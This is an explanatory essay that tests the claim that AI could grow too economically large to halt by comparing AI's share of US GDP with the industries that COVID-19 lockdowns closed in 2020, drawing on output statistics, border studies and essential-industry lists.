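# COVID-19 lockdowns and the claim that AI can become too large a part of the economy to halt

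## What does it mean to say an industry is too large to halt?

In the spring of 2020, governments in most of the world ordered shops, restaurants, theatres and many factories to close, and told people to stay at home, to slow the spread of COVID-19. People now cite these lockdowns as evidence in a dispute about artificial intelligence. Some argue that AI is becoming so large a part of the economy that no government will be able to stop its development, even one that thinks the technology is dangerous. Others reply that governments stopped a great deal of economic activity within weeks in 2020. Whether this reply succeeds depends on what "too large to halt" means, and people mean different things by it.

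The dispute concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the work of building more capable ones. Developers create these systems by training, a long computation that fits a model to vast amounts of data. Running the finished model for users is called inference. Training needs far more hardware in one place than inference does. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, estimates that a frontier training run uses 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, while a cluster of only a few chips can run the finished model.

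A halt means a temporary or permanent government-enforced stop to developing more capable frontier AI. Existing systems may keep running. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* describes a debate among people who all considered AI dangerous but disagreed about whether a pause was possible or wise. They roughly agreed that in a successful pause, governments would ban models trained with more computation than some limit, such as the amount used for OpenAI's GPT-4, and would either leave smaller models and new uses alone or hand them to a regulator. Businesses could then keep using the AI they already had, but would not get the more capable models they were expecting. However, Barnett points out that if developers had already trained a catastrophically dangerous model, governments would have to police inference as well.

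In this dispute, an industry's size usually means its share of gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of everything a country produces for final use in a year. An industry contributes its value added, which is the value of what it produces minus the value of what it buys from other industries. A bakery that sells $100 of bread and buys $40 of flour and electricity adds $60. The value added by all industries sums to approximately GDP. Sales, stock-market valuations and investment budgets are different quantities, but people arguing about AI often switch between them.

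### Three versions of the claim

The strongest version of the claim is that no government can halt an industry that exceeds a certain share of GDP. It allows no exceptions, and it requires a specific threshold to exist, even if nobody knows what it is.

A weaker, graded version of the claim is that each increase in an industry's share of GDP makes a halt less likely, other things being equal. Someone who holds this view can accept that governments have sometimes halted very large industries, and would add only that halting them was harder than halting small ones.

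An industry's size may also be only a proxy for what makes it hard to halt. This could be dependence, meaning how much other activities would lose if the industry's output disappeared and could not quickly be replaced. A town can close its restaurants and cinemas for a month but cannot go without water for a day, even if its waterworks earns less than they do. If dependence is what matters, a small industry that everyone relies on would be harder to halt than a large one that people can do without for a while. Size could also be a proxy for lobbying power, since rich companies can pay for campaigns and threaten politicians with job losses.

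### Who argues this way

*Trump's former AI czar says the quiet part out loud* (Bove, 2026) quotes David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised President Trump on AI until March 2026, as writing that "stopping progress in AI would be equivalent to halting the U.S. economy". His evidence was that AI had supplied 75 percent of GDP growth in the first quarter of the year.

The figure concerns growth, which is small compared with total output. In official data that Bove cites, consumer spending made up 68.1 percent of American GDP but added only 1.08 percentage points to growth, while investment in information-processing equipment, software and research added 1.52 points, out of total growth of 2 percent. Without those 1.52 points, the economy would still have grown by about half a percent. Even the 1.52 points overstate AI's contribution, because they cover software and research of every kind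 and include equipment bought abroad, which statisticians then subtract as imports.

Reporting on AI investment can easily confuse its share of GDP with its share of GDP growth. Sacks, while still in his White House post, warned that a reversal of AI investment would risk a recession and that "we can't afford to go backwards". Asianet Newsable's *David Sacks clarifies he remains opposed to AI bailouts* then described such investment as nearly half of American GDP, when it can only have been half of GDP growth. Import AI's *AI oversight is difficult* cites economists' estimate that the whole American "AI GDP" was about $250 billion in 2025, less than 1 percent of the country's output.

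*AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many contributors work on risks from AI, makes a more careful argument from growth. It criticises people who say they support technology and economic growth but make a single exception for AI. According to the post, simple growth models predict that AI able to substitute for human labour will raise growth rates at least tenfold. AI would then drive nearly all innovation and nearly every improvement in living standards, so stopping it would amount to stopping technology in general. The post compares a pause on AI today to a pause on electricity in 1880, when electricity was only one technology among many but most of the others would come to need it.

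Electricity had almost no share of output in 1880, so the post's argument, if it works, applies to an industry of any present size. It is therefore an argument about future dependence. The post concludes that a halt would forgo a great deal, and that the people who propose one will sound less credible as AI's share of growth rises. It does not claim that governments would be *unable* to halt AI.

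One commenter disputed the economic cost of a pause, arguing that even if AI's basic intelligence stopped increasing at 2027 levels, growth would still accelerate to comfortably above 5 percent a year because engineers would keep adapting existing AI to robotics and other uses. The commenter expected robots to replace at least 10 percent of manual labour by 2030 even with a pause. The author doubted this and replied that "pause" was ambiguous. Most proposals would limit the supply of chips to AI companies, and robots also need chips, both for training and for the simulations that produce much of their training data. Both views were only forecasts, and the disagreement depends mainly on how much of AI's economic value requires new frontier models and how much would come from using existing ones.

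*Financial costs of an AI pause*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quantifies that crux. Written to help protect personal investments and predict how strongly people would oppose a pause, it models two years of drastic international limits beginning in 2028. Under middling assumptions, the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, immediately falls by 27.8 percent. In this model, the kind of value AI produces matters about as much as the amount. Moving AI's "economic centrality" from low to high increases the fall from 22.5 to 31.8 percent, while moving the share of AI's near-term value that requires new training runs from low to high increases it from 22.2 to 31.2 percent.

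The author admits that several inputs are fairly arbitrary, and a commenter objected that the analysis seems to confuse the stock market with the economy. Still, the analysis works out a graded claim about size, in which losses rise steadily with AI's importance and never jump. The author expects these losses to produce only "medium-sized political pressures to weaken the pause", and expects voters worried about their jobs to push the other way.

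Barnett's passage on societal dependence comes closer to the proxy claim. As companies, armed forces and households build AI into what they do, the most visible losses from restraint will grow, and investors will have committed large sums, for instance to data centres, on the assumption that capabilities will keep improving. People may also like the technology if it does dangerous work, contributes to medical discoveries or keeps them company. Barnett thinks the risks of continuing would probably outweigh these immediate losses, but voters and politicians would feel the losses first. Barnett proposes letting inference on existing systems continue, which would make restraint less damaging both economically and politically.

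Barnett treats the influence of AI companies separately from society's dependence on AI. The companies' leaders tend to believe in the benefits of advanced AI and expect enormous personal rewards from it, so they will lobby against restraint and may use their own systems to persuade the public. The paper classes this influence as reversible and societal dependence as difficult to reverse. That is a good reason to separate them, since a government could curb lobbying by changing campaign finance rules, but no similar rule could restore the staff and habits that hospitals and banks had before AI.

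Some advocates of a halt accept the graded claim and argue from it that governments should act while the industry is still small. They say that as AI becomes more valuable, the temptation to continue will grow and the industry's lobby will become richer. But they concede that growth might also make a halt easier, because an AI industry large enough to put many people out of work would have many opponents. Barnett likewise expects job losses and misuse to erode public support. If this effect were strong enough, a larger industry would be easier to halt, at least over some range of sizes, and the graded claim would be wrong for that range.

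None of these writers names a percentage of GDP at which a halt becomes impossible. The strict version usually appears as a prediction that, by the time states could design and agree on a global pause, the money sunk into data centres will have made it too expensive for any national government to accept. This implies a threshold but doesn't specify its level or whether to measure it in output, growth or investment. Barnett's explanation, which applies well beyond GDP, is that nobody currently knows where the "points of no return" lie, and governments may recognise one only after passing it.

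Supporters of a pause have looked for reassurance in industries that public opposition restricted. One comparison used a global AI market of about $196 billion in 2023, German nuclear power that generated roughly $21 billion of value in 2011, and a stock-market value of around $47 billion for the dominant genetically modified seed company of the 1990s. AI looked roughly comparable on some measures, but the comparison mixes sales with valuations, and the AI figure is long out of date. Its author also granted that nothing in the history of seeds or reactors matches the forecasts of explosive growth from AI. The German case is more interesting because the country depended on its nuclear plants for about a fifth of its electricity. The government still closed them after the Fukushima accident of 2011, but it took twelve years, which gave it time to find replacements.

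Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, objects to the thinking behind the strict threshold, which treats economic incentives as "omnipotent" when they are finite and other forces can outweigh them. She lists valuable technologies that societies have slowed or avoided for safety or ethical reasons, including human cloning, geoengineering and vaccines against strep A, whose human trials the American drug regulator banned from the 1970s to the 2000s. Her examples count against the idea that anything profitable is unstoppable. However, most of these technologies never grew into large industries, so they don't show whether an industry can be halted once it has factories, jobs and shareholders.

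### The COVID counterargument

The lockdowns seem to fill that gap, because governments closed businesses that were already large and employed millions of voters.

1. In the spring of 2020 many governments closed, within weeks, industries that together produced a large share of GDP.
2. They did so because they believed they faced an emergency.
3. Frontier AI's share of GDP is no larger than the share those governments closed.
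4. If governments have closed industries with a given combined share of GDP, a share of that size does not by itself make a halt impossible.
5. Therefore frontier AI's share of GDP does not by itself make a halt impossible.

People who use the comparison often want a stronger conclusion, that governments *would* halt AI once they saw an emergency. In one online discussion, a participant said a pause would require people to know that human-level AI was a real prospect, believe that it threatened humanity, regard a pause as a promising answer, and have a plan for carrying it out. Another replied that these beliefs could change as quickly as they had before the lockdowns, when "people went from 'doubt' to 'doing' in a short amount of time", provided the evidence had first become overwhelmingly clear. The argument also holds only if no other difference between AI and a virus matters, such as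 a state's fear that halting AI alone would give its rivals the lead.

In *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) estimates that the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP during the pandemic in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. American agencies value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. Many experts put the risk from AI at 1 percent or higher. These figures support the idea that large economic sacrifices can be reasonable. But Jones assumes that AI development continues and asks how much to spend on making it safer. He also warns that the pandemic was short and that few people think 4 percent was the right amount.

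Jones also attributes the loss to individuals who limited their own activity, which bears on premise 1. Part of the economic collapse of 2020 came from people voluntarily avoiding shops, travel and gatherings, whether or not an order required it. Only the part that governments ordered can show what governments are able to halt. Governments were also not always quick to act. A comment under *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* recalls that the United Kingdom procrastinated over locking down when the Alpha variant appeared, despite its experience of the first wave.

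A strict threshold means that governments never halt industries whose share of GDP is above some level *s*. If governments closed industries with a combined share *c* during the lockdowns, that one case disproves every version of the claim in which *s* is smaller than *c*. Defenders can answer that the true threshold is higher, since nobody has named a number, but they would then be conceding that AI can still be halted while its share is below *c*. They might also say that the threshold applies to a single industry, whereas the lockdowns closed many. That difference shouldn't matter if the obstacle is the cost to the economy, and if the obstacle is instead the political strength of one well-organised industry, the claim is no longer about size.

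The lockdowns are compatible with the graded claim that an industry becomes harder to halt as it grows. Similarly, a heavy smoker who lives to ninety-five disproves the claim that smoking always kills people young, but not the claim that it shortens lives. Governments may have closed much of the economy in 2020 despite its size, because the danger seemed so great, and they might have closed a smaller set of industries sooner or for longer. Testing the graded claim would require comparing cases in which governments saw a similar danger but the industries differed in size. The lockdowns do show that a strong enough belief in an emergency can outweigh whatever resistance size creates, which contradicts the strict claim that an industry past a certain size cannot be halted.

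The same closures may not be a counterexample to the proxy claim. Governments exempted the industries they judged essential to the rest of society. If the businesses they closed were mostly ones people could do without for a few weeks, then the lockdowns went as someone concerned about dependence would have predicted, and they are little evidence that society could safely halt AI systems that hospitals, banks and power grids had come to rely on.

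## How much of the economy did governments close in 2020?

One can calculate the share of GDP that governments closed in 2020 by adding up the pre-lockdown shares of the industries the orders covered, measuring how much output disappeared, or estimating how much disappeared only because of the orders. For the United States, the results range from around a third of the economy to about 1 percent, so the comparison with AI depends heavily on which one is right.

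### How far output fell

American output fell at an annualised rate of 28 percent in the second quarter of 2020, according to FRED's *Real Gross Domestic Product*, a series that the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis publishes from official data. An annualised rate is how much the economy would have shrunk if it had kept shrinking at the same pace for a full year, which it didn't. Four such quarters would have left 72 percent of output, and the fourth root of 0.72 is about 0.921, so output fell by 7.9 percent in the quarter itself. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Domestic Product (Third Estimate), Corporate Profits (Revised), and GDP by Industry* (2020) reported a larger fall at the time, an annualised 31.4 percent, or 9.0 percent in the quarter. People who remember the American economy shrinking by a third that spring are probably remembering an annualised rate.

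Britain's statistics office, ONS (2026), reports a fall of 19.9 percent in the same quarter, compared with the quarter before and not annualised. Under the American convention, this would be a fall of 59 percent, since 0.801^4 is about 0.41.

India uses a third convention and compares each quarter with the same quarter a year earlier. On that basis, output fell by 24.4 percent in April-June 2020, according to the National Statistical Office's *Estimates of Gross Domestic Product for the First Quarter (April-June) of 2021-22* (2021). The first estimate was 23.9 percent, already a larger fall than the 18 percent that economists in a Bloomberg poll had expected, according to BloombergQuint's *India GDP Contracts A Record 23.9% In April-June Quarter*. The figure may be revised again, because the statistics ministry planned to recalculate GDP for earlier years by December 2026 (MoSPI, 2026).

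Measured the way India reports it, American output fell by about 7.4 percent and British output by 21.5 percent, according to revised figures from ONS (2020). So the British and Indian economies shrank by roughly three times as much as the American one. Part of the gap between Britain and America comes from how statisticians measure public services. ONS counts operations and lessons rather than what the government spends on them. When hospitals cancelled treatment and schools closed, its measure of health and social work fell by 27.1 percent and its measure of education by 27.6 percent. ONS advises care in comparing its figures with those of countries that measure these services differently.

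The closures began in March and had already reduced output in the first quarter, so the loss in the spring of 2020 is best measured from the end of 2019. Between then and the second quarter of 2020, GDP fell by 9.1 percent in the United States and 22.1 percent in Britain. These quarterly averages understate the fall in the worst weeks. In April alone, British services output fell by 18.5 percent and construction by 40.2 percent, before both picked up in May and June.

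### The industries that lost most

The losses varied widely between industries. The table lists the American industries that people usually mean when they say governments closed the economy. It shows each industry's share of value added in 2019 and the fall in its output from the last quarter of 2019 to the second quarter of 2020, calculated from the output levels that the Bureau of Economic Analysis published in September 2020.

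| Industry | Share of US GDP, 2019 | Fall in output |
|---|---|---|
| Hotels and restaurants | 3.1% | 46% |
| Arts, entertainment and recreation | 1.1% | 61% |
| Air transport | 0.7% | 25% for all transport and warehousing |
| Retail other than food shops | about 5% | 11% for all retail, food shops included |

Airlines were the main cause of the fall in transport, according to the official release, which has no separate quarterly figure for them. Their share of GDP dropped from 0.7 to 0.3 percent over 2020 as a whole. Retail did better than empty high streets would suggest, partly because the category includes online sellers, whose share of GDP grew.

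Together these industries made up about 10 percent of American GDP, and none of them stopped completely. Restaurants, for example, kept selling takeaway meals. The annualised rates are also misleading here. The official release shows arts and recreation falling by 96.9 percent, which looks like total closure, but output in the quarter fell by 58 percent.

Much of the output America lost came from businesses that no one had ordered to shut. Hotels, restaurants, arts and recreation accounted for only about a fifth of the fall in GDP, 6.6 points of the annualised 31.4. Manufacturing contributed 4.1 points, health care and social assistance 4.0, and professional and business services 3.8. Governments did not set out to close health care, though many states told hospitals to postpone treatment that could wait. Patients also cancelled appointments on their own, and the sector's largest losses were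 in outpatient care.

British hotels and restaurants lost 85.7 percent of their output in the quarter, far more than American ones. Transport equipment output fell by 47.1 percent after widespread factory shutdowns, although the government never ordered factories in England to close. Carmakers themselves decided to stop production because showrooms had shut, parts had stopped arriving and staff could not work at a safe distance. The government had ordered the showrooms to shut, so some of this loss was an indirect effect of the lockdown.

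Three groups of industries, which had produced 45 percent of India's value added a year earlier, accounted for 88 percent of the loss. Construction shrank by 49.5 percent; trade, hotels, transport and communication by 48.1 percent; and manufacturing by 36 percent. Farm output grew by 3.5 percent. Passenger travel on the state-owned railways, which the government suspended, fell by 99.5 percent.

### What economists expected to close

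Two estimates of the exposed share came before any output data existed. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, published *Evaluating the initial impact of COVID-19 containment measures on activity* in late March 2020. Its economists listed the industries that shutdowns affected directly, assumed a loss for each, and weighted the losses by the industries' shares of output. They assumed that car and aircraft manufacturing and personal services such as hairdressing would stop completely, that construction and professional services would lose half their output, and that shops, hotels, restaurants, air travel and entertainment would lose three-quarters. Using the American shares above, the loss in hotels and restaurants would reduce GDP by 0.75 × 3.1, or about 2.3 percent.

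The affected industries made up 30 to 40 percent of output in most of the economies the OECD examined, and the assumed losses totaled a fifth to a quarter of output in many of them. The OECD also estimated that each month of strict containment would take about 2 percentage points off a year's growth. That follows from the upper figure, because losing a quarter of output for a twelfth of a year reduces the year's output by about 2 percent.

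Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Supply and demand shocks in the COVID-19 pandemic* that about a fifth of American GDP and nearly a quarter of jobs were at risk. They scored each occupation by how much of its work people could do from home, and used an Italian government list of essential industries to decide which would stay open. They assumed that every other industry would lose the share of its labour that couldn't work remotely. For demand, they used estimates that the Congressional Budget Office had made years earlier for a severe influenza pandemic. They then counted the larger of the supply and demand losses for each industry. They left knock-on losses, such as a brewery's lost sales when pubs shut, for later work.

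Both estimates were close to Britain's actual fall of 22 percent and more than twice America's. They describe the whole economy under a full shutdown, whereas the second quarter included weeks when many American states had already reopened. More importantly for the argument about AI, neither estimate separates the effect of government orders from the effect of fear. The OECD's figure of a three-quarters loss in air travel would be the same whether governments had grounded the planes or passengers had stopped booking, and the influenza figures that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues used for demand are estimates of how frightened consumers behave.

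### How much of the fall did the orders cause?

Official statistics don't show how much of the economy governments closed. The Bureau of Economic Analysis warned that the pandemic's effects "cannot be separately identified" in its data, and the Office for National Statistics attributed the collapse in British output to both public health restrictions and voluntary distancing. The Bureau's *Gross Domestic Product by State, 2nd Quarter 2020* (2020) provides some evidence. It shows that output fell in all 50 states, including South Dakota, whose governor refused to order people to stay at home or businesses to close. The largest falls were in Hawaii and Nevada, at annualised rates of 42.2 percent, or about 13 percent in the quarter. Both states depend on visitors from elsewhere, who could stay away whatever the local rules were.

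Separating the two causes requires comparing places where people faced the same danger under different rules. *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion* (2020), by the University of Chicago economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson, does this along borders within the United States. It uses phone-location data on visits to more than two million businesses to compare those in the same industry and commuting area that were subject to different orders. For example, Moline, Illinois, and Davenport, Iowa, face each other across the Mississippi and share a local economy, but only Illinois ordered its residents to stay at home. Customers on both sides of the border would have been reading the same news about the outbreak, so a difference in visits should come from the orders.

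Visits to businesses fell by about 60 percent, and lockdown orders explained only 7 of those 60 percentage points. Visits had begun to drop before the orders took effect, and they dropped further in counties with more COVID deaths. Customers also moved from busy shops to quieter ones in the same industry, which the orders did not require. When states lifted their orders, visits rose only about as much as the orders had reduced them.

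The method could understate the orders' effect. If Illinois's order persuaded people in Davenport that the danger was serious, they would have stayed at home because of an order that didn't apply to them, and the comparison would count this as voluntary. Chains that closed branches nationwide after a few large states acted would also shrink the measured difference. Customers who crossed the river to find an open shop would have the opposite effect, making the order look more powerful than it was. The phone data cover visits by customers, so they reveal little about factories or offices.

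Another of their results matters more for whether governments can halt a particular industry. The orders shifted many visits from businesses that governments classed as non-essential to essential ones, and from restaurants and bars to groceries. The effects on the businesses that the orders targeted were therefore larger than the small total effect. Governments could evidently suppress particular industries by more than 7 points, and the wider economy lost little because people spent their money elsewhere.

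In March 2020, Denmark closed restaurants, shopping centres and hairdressers, while Sweden left them open with much lighter restrictions. *Social distancing laws cause only small losses of economic activity during the COVID-19 pandemic in Scandinavia* (Sheridan et al., 2020) compares spending in the two countries, using the transactions of about 860,000 customers of a bank that operates in both. Spending fell by around 25 percent in Sweden and 29 percent in Denmark. If Danes would have cut their spending as much as Swedes even without the closures, the closures accounted for about 4 of the 29 percentage points, almost the same proportion as in the comparison along the Mississippi.

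The Danish closures changed behaviour most among the young, who had the least to fear from the virus. Danes under 30 cut their spending by more than young Swedes did, whereas Danes over 70 cut theirs by less than old Swedes, perhaps because the closures made it safer for them to go out. The larger effect on the young is about what one would expect, since an order changes little for people who already want to do what it requires.

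The International Monetary Fund (IMF) found a more even split, with lockdowns and voluntary distancing contributing about equally to the fall in people's movements over the first three months of each country's epidemic. *The Great Lockdown*, a chapter of its October 2020 *World Economic Outlook*, compared phone-based data on movement in 128 countries with the strictness of each country's lockdown and its number of recorded infections, a proxy for fear of the virus. Voluntary distancing contributed more in rich countries, where more people could work from home or live on savings, and less in poor ones.

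The IMF's figure covers more countries, but its design is weaker. Recorded infections are a poor measure of fear, particularly in March 2020, when few countries could test many people. If people were frightened by what they saw in Italy before their own country had many cases, and their governments locked down that same week, the method would attribute some of the effect of that fear to the lockdown. The border and Scandinavian comparisons handle this problem better, but they cover rich countries where people could afford to stay at home. For the United States, I would give more weight to the estimate of an eighth than to the estimate of a half.

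India is probably the clearest case of government orders causing most of the economic decline. The government locked down the whole country from 25 March 2020 with about four hours' notice, when it had recorded some 500 cases and around ten deaths among more than 1.3 billion people. Few Indians had yet seen the disease, and millions of day labourers had no savings to live on if they chose to stay home. Because the lockdown was national, researchers can't compare neighbouring areas with and without orders, so the exact split between the effects of orders and voluntary caution is unknown. But if even half of the 24.4 percent fall in output was due to the orders, they cut national output by about 12 percent.

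Applying these ratios to the American fall of 9.1 percent gives a rough range for what the orders cost, from about 1.1 percent of GDP at Goolsbee and Syverson's ratio to about 4.5 percent at the IMF's. For Britain's fall of 22.1 percent, the range is about 2.6 to 11 percent. The calculation crudely treats visits and movement as output, but it shows how far the headline figures overstate the losses that governments imposed. A restaurant owner with no customers loses little when the state shuts the dining room, and has little reason to fight the decision. AI companies facing a halt would still have their customers and investors, unless these had become frightened too, so the order itself would have to stop nearly all of the activity.

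### Did leaders expect a larger cost?

Defenders of the comparison can reasonably reply that a government's willingness to halt an industry should be judged by the cost it expected when it acted. In the spring of 2020 governments expected an enormous cost, and economists only later worked out that the orders had a small effect. When Narendra Modi announced India's lockdown, he told the country that it would carry an economic cost and that saving lives came first.

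The first lockdown orders are weak evidence that governments knowingly closed a large part of the economy. Britain locked down on 23 March and India on 25 March, just before the OECD published its estimate. Both governments were acting on alarming projections of deaths and had little idea how the closures would affect output. The extensions are better evidence. On 14 April the Office for Budget Responsibility, Britain's official fiscal forecaster, published a scenario in which a three-month lockdown cut second-quarter output by 35 percent. Two days later ministers, who had seen that figure, extended the lockdown for at least three more weeks.

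This rules out the idea that governments closed things only because they thought it would be cheap, but it doesn't show that ministers expected the order itself to cost 35 percent. No companion scenario showed what would happen if the government lifted the restrictions while the virus was spreading. A minister who thought that people would stay at home anyway, or that overwhelmed hospitals would wreck the economy, could have regarded most of the 35 percent as already lost and the extra cost of the order as modest.

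In the scenario, output also recovered quickly once the restrictions ended, so GDP for the whole year would be about 13 percent lower. Governments renewed their orders a few weeks at a time and could stop whenever the harm became too great. The lockdowns are therefore evidence against the claim that governments cannot halt activity above a fixed share of a quarter's output, but they are weaker evidence that governments could sustain a halt that might last years.

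### AI's share of the same economy

Any comparison with AI should use the same measure, value added as a share of GDP. *Where is AI in GDP statistics?* (Korinek and McKelvey 2026), a brief for the Peterson Institute for International Economics, gives the best available estimate. It treats everything that produces AI as a single industry and puts American "AI GDP" at about $250 billion in 2025, the figure that the newsletter Import AI reported. American GDP was roughly $30.8 trillion that year, so AI's share was about 0.8 percent, slightly more than that of airlines in 2019 and less than that of arts, entertainment and recreation.

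The 0.8 percent figure is preliminary and imprecise. In the underlying working paper, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) disclose that Korinek also works at the Anthropic Institute, which belongs to an AI company, though he did the research in his academic posts. Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2026), economists at the Bureau of Economic Analysis who would be measuring the production of AI and its effect on the economy, write that little is known about either. The figure also includes inference, which most proposals for a halt would allow to continue on existing systems. The part at risk is therefore smaller, but Korinek and McKelvey list the division of computing between training and inference among the data that statisticians still need.

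Korinek and McKelvey also find that AI output, adjusted for quality, grew by more than 2,000 percent a year in 2024 and 2025. Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026) partly explains why the industry's share of GDP has grown far more slowly. GDP records what buyers pay, and more efficient chips and better algorithms let each dollar buy more AI output. Prices for a given level of ability have fallen almost as fast as output has risen. Market prices are the right measure for comparing AI's share of GDP with those of restaurants and airlines, which are also counted at what customers paid. They may be a poor measure of dependence, meaning what users would lose if AI disappeared.

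Investment is different from value added, and mixing the two makes AI look much larger. The Economic Policy Institute's *An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S* puts the kinds of spending that the AI boom might be raising at about 7.7 percent of GDP. This total covers data-centre and power construction, information-processing equipment, software, and research and development, so it includes payroll software, laptops and drug companies' laboratories, nearly all of which would exist without AI. Data-centre construction alone was only about 0.1 percent of GDP.

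An industry's contribution to growth is roughly its share of GDP multiplied by its growth rate. Data-centre construction, at 0.1 percent of GDP, grew by about 40 percent in a year, so it contributed about 0.04 percentage points of growth. A small industry can supply much of a country's growth if it grows fast enough. If an industry with 1 percent of GDP doubles in a year when the whole economy grows by 2 percent, it supplies half of that growth. If a government had prevented the doubling, the economy would still have grown by 1 percent, whereas most economies shrank in 2020.

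The wider group of AI-related investment added 0.76 points to growth in the first half of 2025, compared with an average of 0.4 points between 2007 and 2019. The Economic Policy Institute attributes only the excess over that average, about 0.35 points, to AI. By the first quarter of 2026, equipment, software and research were adding the 1.52 points that Bove reported, so AI's contribution to growth has increased.

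Imports reduce the domestic figures further. When an American company buys a $100 server containing $70 of foreign parts, investment rises by $100, imports rise by $70, and GDP rises by $30. The Economic Policy Institute's analysis suggests that a third or more of the equipment may come from abroad. If a third of the whole 0.35-point excess was imported, about 0.23 points remain. Chip factories in Taiwan and their suppliers would also bear part of the cost of orders cancelled in a halt, which would reduce the cost to the United States but make a halt less welcome in Taiwan.

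The table sets these figures beside those for 2020.

| United States | Percent of GDP |
|---|---|
| Fall in output, end of 2019 to second quarter of 2020 | 9.1 |
| Part caused by orders, at the IMF's ratio | about 4.5 |
| Part caused by orders, at Goolsbee and Syverson's ratio | about 1.1 |
| Hotels, restaurants, arts and recreation, 2019 | 4.2 |
| AI value added, 2025 (Korinek and McKelvey) | about 0.8 |
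| All investment of the kinds that include AI, 2025 (Economic Policy Institute) | 7.7 |

The premise that AI is no larger than what governments closed in 2020 was true in 2025, when AI's share of the economy was below every measure of what they closed. It was a fifth of the share of hotels, restaurants, arts and recreation, and less than a tenth of the total fall in output. Even if a halt had wiped out the entire industry, including the inference that most proposals would allow, the direct loss would have been smaller than the lowest estimate of what the orders cost. Falling share prices and losses among businesses that use AI would have added to it, but the lockdowns had indirect costs too.

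The margin over the lowest estimate is thin, however, and may already be gone. American spending on computing for AI grew about 2.4 times a year, from $37 billion in 2023 to $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025, according to Import AI's summary of Korinek and McKelvey's work. If AI's value added kept to that pace while GDP grew by 5 percent a year in current dollars, its share would reach about 1.9 percent in 2026 and 4.4 percent in 2027. During 2026 it would pass the 1.1 percent that American orders may have removed, and a year later it would pass the combined share of hotels, restaurants, arts and recreation. Spending may well slow before then. But this comparison is likely to need replacing within a couple of years, perhaps with one based on India, where the orders probably removed far more.

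The total loss also depends on how long a shutdown lasts. An economy that runs 9.1 percent below its earlier level for one quarter loses about 2.3 percent of a year's GDP. If a halt eliminated all of AI's value added, at its 2025 level, the loss would take almost three years to reach that amount. That is a long time for an emergency measure, but short compared with some proposed pauses. This comparison counts only the output that AI already produces. Opponents of a halt worry mostly about lost future growth, and the 2020 accounts contain no comparable loss because people expected closed businesses to reopen.

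## Which industries stayed open, and does dependence matter more than size?

When governments decided what to close in 2020, they mainly considered what people could not do without for the next few weeks, and gave little thought to each industry's share of GDP. In the United States, states consulted a list from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal agency that helps protect systems such as power grids and telephone networks. CISA's *Guidance on the Essential Critical Infrastructure Workforce* (2020), dated 19 March, was only advice, because states and cities issued the orders. It had 14 headings, from health care and water to banking and chemicals, and CISA deliberately made it "overly inclusive".

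CISA's list included many small industries that larger ones need. For example, it included the makers of pallets and crates because manufacturers and distributors can't ship goods without them. Restaurants are a far larger industry, but the list divided their workers by function, including cooks who prepared takeaway meals but not waiters in dining rooms.

CISA's list covered almost everything an AI company needs. It included data-centre operators, among them the engineers who maintain the cooling, as well as cloud computing, undersea cable stations and companies that supply chips for critical infrastructure. Under defence, it covered aerospace and software engineers and the staff of any Department of Defense contractor. The entry for data centres did not distinguish between kinds of computing, so a centre training a model was as exempt as one storing hospital records.

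Italy's list of exempt industries was legally binding. The government suspended industrial production and commerce except for activities whose official classification codes appeared in an annex to its decree (Camera di Commercio di Lecce, 2020). The decree, *DPCM 22 marzo 2020* (Presidenza del Consiglio dei ministri, 2020), allowed other companies to continue if their staff worked remotely. They could also stay open if they supplied an exempt industry and told the prefect, the national government's representative in the province, which companies they were supplying. Officials could not have identified every indispensable supplier in advance, so this rule let businesses identify themselves. Aerospace, defence and other strategically important industries could operate with the prefect's permission (Camera di Commercio di Mantova, 2020).

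Exempting data centres from lockdowns was easy because few people work in them and computing doesn't spread a virus. A government that halted AI would have to decide whether to exempt the technology it considered dangerous. The closest parallel in 2020 is meatpacking, an essential industry whose plants were spreading the disease.

### The order to keep meat plants running

Workers in meat plants stand close together for long shifts. Steinberg, Kennedy and colleagues (2020) reported in *COVID-19 Outbreak Among Employees at a Meat Processing Facility* that 929 employees at a South Dakota plant, about a quarter of its workforce, tested positive between 16 March and 25 April. The plant began closing on 12 April. According to *Modeling transmission dynamics and effectiveness of worker screening programs for SARS-CoV-2*, closures and slowdowns affected a quarter of American meat-processing capacity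 in April and May, and production had fallen 20 percent by the end of April.

On 28 April President Trump signed *Executive Order 13917* (2020). In it he gave the agriculture secretary the president's powers under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government direct private production, and instructed him to ensure that meat and poultry plants kept operating under federal safety guidance. Trump justified the order by the country's dependence on the plants. He wrote that closing one large beef plant could eliminate more than 10 million servings in a day, and that closing a single meat or poultry plant could severely disrupt supplies to an entire grocery chain.

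The order affected local officials immediately. Health officials in Virginia dropped a recommendation to close one plant, and officials in Utah said they could not close another because of the order, according to the investigative news organisation ProPublica.

The country may have depended on the plants less than Trump claimed. *Now to Get Rid of Those Pesky Health Departments!* (2022), a staff report from the Democratic-led House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, concluded that the industry's warnings of a shortage were baseless. The chief executive of Smithfield Foods had said publicly that closing a plant was pushing the country "perilously close to the edge" of its meat supply. Three days later, he asked industry representatives to announce that there was enough meat to export. Lawyers at the meatpacker Tyson Foods had drafted a version of the order, which the industry passed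 to the administration. The industry's trade association replied that the subcommittee had cherry-picked its data and judged an emergency in hindsight, and Smithfield said its concerns had been real.

More than 59,000 workers at five of the largest meatpacking companies caught the virus in the first year of the pandemic, and at least 269 died. The subcommittee cited research linking the plants to between 4,300 and 5,200 deaths by late July 2020, most of them presumably in the surrounding communities.

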